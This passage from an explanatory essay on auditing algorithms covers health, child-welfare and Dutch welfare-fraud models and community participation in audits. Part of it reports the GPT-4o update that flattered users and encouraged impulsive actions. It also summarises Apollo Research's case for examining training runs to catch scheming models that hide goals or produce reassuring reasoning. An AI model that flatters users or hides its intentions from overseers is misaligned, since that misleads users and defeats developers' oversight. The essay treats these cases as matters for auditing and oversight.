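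The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but that figure comes from a separate simulation. The researchers kept the original scores and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This measures how large the disparity was. None of the three new models reduced it by that much.

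Doctors had a say in most enrolments, so they could have made up for the bad target. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random from each band of scores. This difference may be chance (the paper reports P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

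Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, so they could only infer why it had chosen to predict cost. They thought the choice was reasonable because the extra care is partly meant to save money, insurers' records make costs easy to measure, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading programs by how well they predicted cost. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for release when the paper came out.

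The hospital had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records, which was enough for most of this audit. An auditor who is refused access by a developer should therefore ask the developer's customers for data.

### One score for a whole family

When someone reports suspected child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether to investigate. Since 2016, screeners have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each child from 1 to 20, to help them decide. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union examined several of the design choices behind the tool.

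Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) has said that it invites researchers to use its data and gives out the model's weights on request. The ACLU team requested and received the weights of several versions, anonymised records from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, and three months of data from the tool in use in 2021. They could retrain the 2021 version but didn't have the data for its replacement.

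The audited version predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Allegheny County's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" in that time. The page may refer to a newer version, but that description would have been misleading for the audited one. The authorities decide which children enter foster care, so a model that predicts placement also learns from any bias in their past decisions.

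#### The household score

Call screeners see the highest score in the household, or a label based largely on it, rather than a separate score for each child. Gerchick and colleagues imagine a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The family counts as high risk because of the 15-year-old's score, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the label.

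An invented calculation shows how this rule affects larger families. Suppose that each child has a 10 percent chance of a high score and that one high score is enough to flag the household. If the children's scores are independent, a household with *n* children has this chance of a flag:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 10 percent for one child, 19 percent for two and 34 percent for four, although no child in the larger family is at greater risk. Real siblings share parents and much of the same data, so their scores tend to be similar and the increase would be smaller.

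In the county's records, the household rule would have labelled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The children's individual scores were distributed much more evenly. Family size doesn't explain the whole gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children.

There is a reasonable case for using the highest score. County staff already had to assess every child named in a report before the tool existed, and a screener who saw only the alleged victim's score might miss a sibling in danger. But the county could have shown screeners all the scores. The developers also mostly reported the tool's accuracy per child, although staff received one result per household, and the tool sometimes performed worse when measured by household.

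#### Retraining without some of the data

Gerchick and colleagues also retrained the model without certain variables and measured the effect on its AUC (also called AUROC). Here, AUC measures how well the model ranked children who later entered foster care above those who did not. The developers had trained the model to do well on this measure.

Among Black households, 27 percent included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of other households. Removing the probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Parents can do nothing to change variables that record whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. When the team removed all of these variables, the AUC also fell to 0.737.

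Removing these "ever" variables hardly reduced accuracy, but it narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among reports with at least five people, the tool recommended investigating Black households 17.4 percentage points more often than others, and removing the variables lowered that gap to 15.6 points. The reduction is still reason enough to drop them, but most of the gap must have come from something else.

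The documents showed how the developers had chosen their threshold for selecting variables, which retraining could not reveal. In a footnote to a 2017 report, the developers called the threshold "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by "trial and error". The threshold could have determined whether a family's psychiatric diagnoses counted towards its score.

#### The county's reply, and a different comparison

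The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. The tool's designers didn't respond either, according to ACLU of Florida. According to a report carried by Youth Today, a county spokesman declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about criticism of the tool's data.

The county had earlier given a general justification in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2019). It agreed with its ethics reviewers that, because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, it would be ethically troubling not to use the most accurate measure of risk. This is a reason to prefer the tool to unaided judgement, but a weak reason to choose an AUC of 0.739 over one of 0.737.

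Some evidence also favours the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool. They found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in decisions to investigate by 19 percent. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under contract and still work with the county.

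Their result is compatible with the ACLU's because they compared the tool with screeners working without it, while the ACLU compared it with other possible designs. The tool may well have been fairer than the county's old practice and less fair than it could easily have been. Auditors should therefore always report which alternative they compared a tool with.

Auditors also need to see how staff respond to the scores, which they can't learn from the written override policy. Earlier research cited by the ACLU found that Allegheny's screeners sometimes disregarded a high score if they thought it mostly reflected poverty, and that their decisions reduced the racial gap the tool alone would have produced. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores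 and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they usually kept to their own decision, saying the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context.

### Testing Rotterdam's variables one at a time

The Lighthouse reporters didn't have the labels that recorded who had broken the rules, so they couldn't retrain Rotterdam's model to try a different target or find out how it would have worked without its language variables. But they could change people's details and run the model again.

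They tested each of the 315 variables in two ways. First they compared the scores of real people with and without a characteristic. Then they made copies of the data that differed only in that characteristic, such as one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored each copy. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from that variable.

The two tests could give quite different results. In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09. Much of the gap therefore came from other characteristics associated with being a parent, and deleting the parenthood variable would not have removed it. Women's average scores, by contrast, were 0.01 higher than men's in the real data but almost 0.02 higher when the reporters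 changed only gender, so other differences between men and women had partly offset the effect of gender.

Language had a larger effect. Changing all the Dutch-proficiency variables from strong to poor made people about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group.

The reporters also changed several details one after another. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list of about 30,000 that ran from least to most suspicious. Anyone ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation.

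| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Make him a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Give her two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Make her single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Give her trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These figures apply only to this person. The model combined 500 decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question, so being a woman could raise one person's score and lower another's.

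The files helped explain some of the results. Being young raised scores more than anything else, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model also recorded caseworkers' written comments as 1 if there was a comment and 0 if there wasn't. A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes.

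Changing one detail at a time can produce profiles that match almost no real people, such as someone over 60 with a small child, and the model's scores for those profiles mean little. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data made to resemble the original and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said it had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model, and that it now considered the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It would not share details of the replacement it was designing, which it wanted to be free of any appearance of bias. Amsterdam also spent years pursuing that goal.

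The city never ran the bias script, but its director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said staff had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented among the people with the highest scores. An auditor who saw only the script might have concluded that nobody had checked for bias. The city removed some variables and kept using the model until late 2021. That same year, a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs.

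### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A language model has no single target or cut-off, so an auditor needs a different list of decisions. Four of them have a large influence on how a chatbot behaves:

- The reward signals, which are the ratings that training uses to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely.
- The system prompt, or standing instructions.
- The behaviour specification, a document that describes how the developer wants the model to behave.
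- The release decision, including which test results are bad enough to stop a launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers all four. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

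OpenAI traced this partly to a reward signal the update had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. But no test in the release process measured it, so the rule had no effect on whether the update went out. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

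The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A system prompt can change a model's behaviour within hours, so an auditor needs the prompt's dated history as well as its current text.

In this unusually frank account, OpenAI discloses that people inside the company had doubts before the launch and that the company went ahead anyway. The software developer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second as much more in-depth.

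Still, OpenAI decided what to include. Its account doesn't give the weight of each reward signal, the results of the user trial or the names of the people who approved the launch. The company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

An auditor could ask for that experiment, but removing one change might not be enough. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that the problem may have come from the combination. The three changes it named were better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Testing every combination of those three would take 2³ = 8 versions of the model, and the update contained other changes that would require more.

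### Assessing a whole training run

OpenAI explained one update after it had gone wrong. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 5, 2026) argues that outsiders should routinely examine how a frontier model was made, including the versions saved along the way, the training data, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs.

Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Its argument goes like this:

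1. Testers can catch a scheming model if it misbehaves where they can see it, or if they can understand its reasoning well enough to predict how it would act elsewhere.
2. By the end of training, a capable model might do neither. It could choose its moments well, and training could have made its reasoning hard to interpret.
3. Earlier versions of the same model may have been less careful or easier to understand.
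4. Outsiders should therefore examine those versions too.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Apollo calls likely but very uncertain. Apollo also accepts that scheming might be undetectable at every stage. Nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in real use, so the method can't be tested on a known case. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the case for keeping a record of training decisions is sound even if the worry about scheming turns out to be wrong.

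Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, including checkpoint evaluations and data inspections. In checkpoint evaluations, which could start right away, the auditor tests versions of the model saved during training, either directly or by giving the developer a fixed set of tests to run. In data inspections, the auditor examines the example answers, practice tasks and reward signals used in training, along with records of what the model did. If a model began to game its training, these inspections could help the auditor tell whether the cause was one badly made dataset or a pressure present across hundreds of tasks.

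Process reviews come closest to studying design choices. The developer logs each change it made during training and what it had observed that prompted the change, and shares the log with the auditor. Suppose staff notice alarming statements in the model's written reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to write reassuring reasoning whatever it goes on to do, and the developer would then lose a way of spotting trouble. Each log entry could look reasonable on its own, so the auditor has to read the whole sequence.

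Confidentiality is the main obstacle, and how hard it is to overcome depends on what must stay secret. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. A training method may fit into two sentences that an auditor can't unlearn, which leaves little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two saved versions whose behaviour differs sharply. The developer could also run the auditor's search instructions on its own machines, though the auditor would probably need to see some raw examples to improve those instructions.

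Delay to the release should be less of a problem, because an assessment can go on while the developer trains the model. A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many corrections of this kind are too many. Apollo thinks researchers can't agree on a limit until developers reveal how many they make.

### Where the procedure breaks down

Some decisions leave no record. One of Rotterdam's variables gave each person's language as a number, and half the people in the data had a 0. When the reporters asked what 0 meant, de Rotte said the city didn't know. An auditor can still test such a variable, as the reporters did, but can't find out who chose it or what they intended. The audit report should state that no explanation exists, because this shows that the organisation used a variable it couldn't explain to choose whom to investigate.

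For other decisions, people came up with the reasons afterward. People who have to defend an old choice naturally look for the best argument for it, and may sincerely believe it was their reason all along. An auditor can ask what else would exist if the reason were genuine. If a county says it kept probation data for accuracy, someone should have compared the model with and without that data before the launch, and there should be a dated file with the result. It also helps to interview staff before they read the audit's findings. An unflattering explanation deserves more trust than a flattering one, so the Allegheny developers were probably being honest when they called their choice of threshold "rather arbitrary."

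Retraining may also cost too much. Gerchick and colleagues could retrain Allegheny's model repeatedly because it was a fairly simple statistical formula. No developer will repeat the full training of a frontier model eight times for an auditor. Cheaper substitutes include repeating only the last stage of training, trying the alternative on a smaller model, or changing the system prompt. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so auditors should report which model they tested. The developer may already have done some of this testing. OpenAI says that it often tests many minor adjustments independently before combining them into an update, so an auditor should ask for those results before requesting a new experiment.

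Even a full rerun on old records can't show whether an alternative design would leave people better off. Obermeyer and colleagues could work out which patients a different target would have selected, but not how much healthier the extra care would have made them. In Allegheny the tool influences which families the county investigates, and so which children enter foster care and what appears in later data. Testing an alternative's effect on people requires a trial in which the organisation uses it on real cases and follows what happens to them.

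## Involving the people the system affects

An auditor can retrain a model without some of its data and measure who would gain and who would lose. Choosing the better version also requires judging how bad each kind of error is and which facts about people are fair to use. These are value judgments, and the people affected by the errors have at least as good a claim to make them as the people who build or audit the system.

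Auditors seldom consult the people a system affects. In the survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation of anyone doing so. Client agreements may have prevented some of the others from sharing their documentation.

### Turning a design choice into a question

Most people can't judge a list of 315 variables, and they don't need to. An auditor can prepare a design choice for them in four steps:

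1. Take one decision from the files, along with the alternatives.
2. Work out what each alternative would do to people, and give the result as a number of cases.
3. Describe what happens to someone on the wrong end of each error, preferably in the words of a person it has happened to.
4. Ask which outcome is more acceptable and why. Leave out anything the auditor can settle by testing.

Here is how this might look for some of the systems already described.

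| What the files record | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|
| Allegheny County's model used juvenile probation records, which raised its AUC from 0.737 to 0.739 | Take 1,000 pairs of children, one of whom later entered foster care. With these records the model ranks two more pairs correctly. Is that a good enough reason to count a teenager's record against the family? |
| A hospital's software predicted medical costs | If a care programme has 100 places, should they go to the patients likely to cost the most or to the ones who are most ill? |
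| Rotterdam investigated people with scores in the top tenth | How many honest people may the city investigate to find one who broke the rules? |
| Rotterdam's model used caseworkers' comments | Should a caseworker's notes about you help decide whether the city investigates you? |

Measures of fairness take more preparation. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the error rates of the model's first version, which can be converted into numbers of people.

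| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 of every 1,000 | 530 of every 1,000 |
| Flagged by mistake | 137 of every 1,000 | 177 of every 1,000 |
| Flags that were mistaken | 40 of every 100 | 33 of every 100 |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 26 of every 100 | 44 of every 100 |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. An honest applicant might care most about the last row, and an official who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everybody might care most about the third. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It couldn't have equalised all four, because narrowing one gap tends to widen another when the groups' applications need investigation at different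 rates. Lighthouse calls the choice a matter of values and context, and people who have never heard of a "false positive share" can use this table to discuss it.

People affected by a system will probably weigh its trade-offs better in a group than on a questionnaire, since they can change their minds after hearing from someone in a different position. Drawing on experience in Amsterdam, Fontes and Jansen value public participation for this kind of deliberation (*Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, 2025).

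Whoever writes the questions has a lot of influence over the answers. If each question offers a choice between two versions of a system, none of the options lets people say that the city shouldn't have the system at all. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam said this anyway.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an AI system, was supposed to take over this first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. This account comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment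 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which is based on documents and interviews.

The designers took a lot of care. They used a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual variables. It had 15 variables, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it.

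#### The council's objections

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council did not approve. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s.

In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But after two more meetings the members still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices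 them early.

The council then stopped working with the developers, and the city carried on. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. They had reason to, because a national scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government the year before. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

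#### The tests and the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which is unusual. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

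To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those that hadn't. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't noticed, because it never checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to women with a migration background, for instance, even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

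In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also had a new bias, wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flag about 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain.

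In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Koning and others had wanted about one more year to improve the model.

#### Was the council right?

The council's worry about discrimination proved correct. Its main objection, though, was about proportionality, as the council questioned whether the city should score applicants at all. The city kept measuring whether the model treated groups equally, but even an unbiased model would have left that question open.

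The council's position also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own figures, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in its own right. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. If the council had been able to stop the project in 2022, the city would have saved money and spared some applicants a needless investigation, but it would not have run the pilot and might have gone on believing that its model worked.

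Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, on a city website, lists Smart Check as an example and says that the council "provided valuable input", but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop.

Amsterdam abolished the council in January 2024. The city said it did so because an evaluation had found that the council wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its published decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the abolition was connected to it. For about a year the city consulted welfare organisations without any formal rules, and then set up a smaller council.

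### Who takes part, and who pays them

The affected community is usually larger than the group that complains. For a welfare model, it includes people the city investigated, people who were scored but not investigated, the partners and children of both groups, and people who didn't apply because they feared an investigation. An auditor who recruits only people with a grievance will hear a lot about people being wrongly flagged and little about errors that made someone's payment too low.

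Members of the public can't simply stand in for the people a system affects. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A citizens' panel drawn from a whole city could therefore approve a system that most of the people it affects reject.

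Welfare organisations can find participants quickly and give them some protection, but their staff may have different priorities from the people they speak for. Random invitations reach people who belong to no organisation. But the city holds the addresses, so it would have to send the invitations, and many recipients might mistake a letter from the welfare office for the start of an investigation. A sensible mix would include organisations, people drawn at random, and people the system has already harmed.

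It matters who selects the members. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members of Amsterdam's new council and wrote the profile they have to fit. Members of the old council can't join, which the city says is to give other people a turn. Whatever the city's motive, this excluded the people who knew most about Smart Check. Later that year, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) reserved at least six of the twelve seats for clients or representatives of their organisations.

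Members of the new council can receive an expense allowance up to the Dutch limit for untaxed volunteer payments. Deloitte's fee suggests what the city will pay for advice it regards as professional. Participants in an audit should get a fee comparable to that of other outside advisers, along with travel, childcare and interpreters. The organiser also has to make sure beforehand that the fee won't reduce any benefits participants receive. The money should come through the auditor or an independent fund, and participants should get the same amount whether they object to the system or approve of it.

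### When they enter and what they see

The Participation Council first heard about Smart Check two years after design work began. By then the city had decided the system's purpose, and the council's members could influence only details such as the choice of variables. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

People who are consulted at the beginning can suggest a different purpose for the system. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and excessive paperwork. At the testing stage, participants can say which groups to compare. A parent on welfare might well have told the developers to check for bias against parents. Before a pilot, participants can help decide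 which results would end it. Once a system is running, the people it affects are often the first to notice when it goes wrong.

Council members need to see the alternatives, the results for each group, some worked cases and the best arguments against the system. The new council's rules require the city to provide information in good time and explain policy questions. City staff also take the minutes and write up the council's advice as the council wishes. That saves the unpaid members a lot of work, but it makes them dependent on the city, which they are supposed to judge. An adviser chosen by the members would be better. The council has six weeks to respond to a request, with one extension of up to four weeks, and the city may ignore late advice.

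### Advising, deciding and vetoing

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds "enormous variation" in what AI projects call participation and offers a framework for judging how much say participants have. Participants are mostly consulted, meaning they comment on a design and the developers decide what to do with the comments.

The new Amsterdam council has slightly more power than that, because the city must expressly consider any advice it receives on time. A stronger rule would require the city to answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any refusal. Participants could also make some decisions themselves, such as which of the four fairness measures the city should equalise.

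The strongest power affected people can have is a veto, and German works councils, which employees elect, have something close to one. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer can't introduce software that monitors its staff unless the works council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute.

A fair argument against giving a body like the Participation Council a veto is that fifteen unelected people could block a policy that also affects taxpayers and other residents. But in Amsterdam the elected representatives didn't decide either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, said the city informed the council about Smart Check but never asked it to vote.

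One reasonable division would let the affected people decide which errors are worse and have elected representatives vote publicly on whether to use the system, after hearing the affected people's advice. The participants could also have the right to suspend the system if its errors exceeded a limit both sides had agreed beforehand. The case for giving participants a veto is stronger in the private sector, where no elected council can hold the vote.

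### When ordinary users do the auditing

People can also look for problems themselves. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which users had found harmful behaviour in systems they already used, and studied four of them closely. They describe four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests possible explanations with them, and gets the company to fix it. Many cases never reach the last phase.

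In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a darker-skinned colleague, and the site's cropping algorithm cut the colleague out of the preview. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. After somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie explained the result, users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it. After thousands of users had joined in the testing, the company promised to rely less on the algorithm and give people more control over how their pictures appeared.

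The other three cases suggest that attention doesn't depend much on the strength of the evidence. In 2019 the same algorithm cropped out the heads of two women in a group picture but kept those of the two men, and hardly anyone joined in the testing. Business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to advertise. They got a lot of publicity, but their lawsuits failed for lack of scientific evidence. Booking.com users discovered that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right, and although they got little publicity, the company later lowered the minimum to 1.

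Shen and colleagues found their cases partly by searching news and social media, so they will have missed audits that got no public attention. In several of the 15 cases, the "ordinary user" was a researcher with relevant expertise. The method also requires users to be able to see the system's output and try again. A Twitter user can quickly post another picture, but a woman applying for welfare can't submit a second application as a man to see whether the city still investigates.

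*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) studied how 23 users searched for harmful behaviour in algorithms. The users' own experiences of bias strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found, and they made better sense of their findings together than alone.

#### Auditing a toxicity filter with IndieLabel

An individual can find a few bad results by hand, but proving that a system fails regularly usually means labelling thousands of examples. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to get around this. They tested it on Perspective API, software that publishers such as The New York Times use to flag toxic comments. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how an audit works:

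1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool learns to predict how this person would rate the rest of a large dataset. It does so by comparing the 20 ratings with those of the many people who labelled the system's training data.
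3. The user picks a topic, or defines one with a list of words, and sees a chart of where Perspective API disagrees with their predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the disputed comments, selects the clearest errors and writes a report explaining them.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Seventeen people without technical training tried it and found the same problems as earlier expert audits, plus some that experts had rarely reported. Perspective API missed veiled forms of hate and flagged former slurs that the groups concerned now use for themselves.

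The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community. A developer has to choose between these views, and the audit at least makes that choice visible.

The tool has two weaknesses. First, most of the ratings behind each chart are predictions of what the user would say, so the user has to read the actual comments before reporting a problem. Second, step 2 requires each rater's individual labels, so this kind of audit would be impossible if a company released only the average for each comment. Auditors who want the public to take part should ask for the individual labels.

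#### Newer community audits

Recent projects have focused more on groups that share a particular situation. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that helps people notice harms in generative AI, compare notes and describe what they find in a form developers can use. They ran a three-week study with user auditors and then interviewed people who build generative AI products.

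*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i. Local context affected which outputs the educators found worrying and which tools they needed. A general-purpose checklist written elsewhere would probably have missed some of these concerns and needs.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a platform where community members donate their chatbot conversations and note what they wanted and whether they got it. These notes could reveal failures that an outsider reading the transcript would overlook, such as a polite, fluent answer that sends someone to the wrong benefits office.

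In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer people with no training in auditing examined hypothetical AI systems using a list of types of harm and a set of guided questions. They drew on their own experience to identify concrete harms. The method still needs to be tested on a system that people use.

### General-purpose models

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains why participation is harder with the large models behind chatbots. Developers train these models for an open-ended range of future uses, so nobody can say beforehand who will be affected, whereas a welfare model has a known purpose and a list of the people it scores. The large companies that build chatbot models don't answer to any particular community. Patients, tenants and schoolchildren could all have a stake in the same model and want different things from it.

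The paper proposes involving people closer to where a model is used. People in one field, such as journalism or clinical care, could agree on shared rules and tools, and a community could then help shape each application. This makes the problem manageable, because a hospital, for example, can identify its patients. But the developer still makes the decisions that affect every application, such as what to reward in the model's training.

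Feedback buttons don't fill that gap. OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on ratings of whether users liked an answer, but it couldn't learn from those ratings whether users wanted a chatbot trained to give answers they would like.

### Taking part in a confidential audit

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement to get access to a company may not be able to show affected people the design choices those people are supposed to judge. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 15 of 43 auditors said they lacked the access they needed to people who had used the system or would use it.

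Much of the conflict disappears if the auditor sorts the material first. The table of Smart Check's errors contains no code or personal data. Most questions about which error is worse can also be asked without either, and an organisation that calls such error totals secret should have to explain why.

Participants can also propose tests without seeing any records. Amsterdam ran the Lighthouse reporters' analyses on its own computers and returned only group totals. The process took a long time, the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the reporters had to trust the city's figures. Still, a group of welfare recipients with a technical adviser could request tests in the same way.

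If a decision depends on secret material, the community could choose a few delegates to see it under a confidentiality agreement. German works councils offer a precedent. Their members must protect the trade secrets they learn, and the law lets the councils call in an expert at the employer's expense when they assess AI.

Delegates might have to tell their neighbours that a system is acceptable without saying why. The agreement should let them publish their conclusions, say whether these depend on something secret, and disagree with the auditor. It should also limit their liability. Unlike a consultancy, someone living on benefits can't afford a dispute over an accidental leak, and the threat of one could keep them quiet.

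Everyone else would rely on a public summary that lists each important choice, the alternatives, who gains and loses, the reason given and what the organisation has withheld. The auditor should write it, and the delegates should check it against what they saw. Someone also has to keep it up to date. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the tool as out of use. But it still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Two years earlier, the pilot had cast serious doubt on the first claim and contradicted the second.

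Even when only a few specialists can be allowed to see the evidence about a frontier model, the public can discuss the resulting trade-off, such as how many legitimate medical questions a chatbot may refuse in order to block one dangerous request.

### Objections to participation

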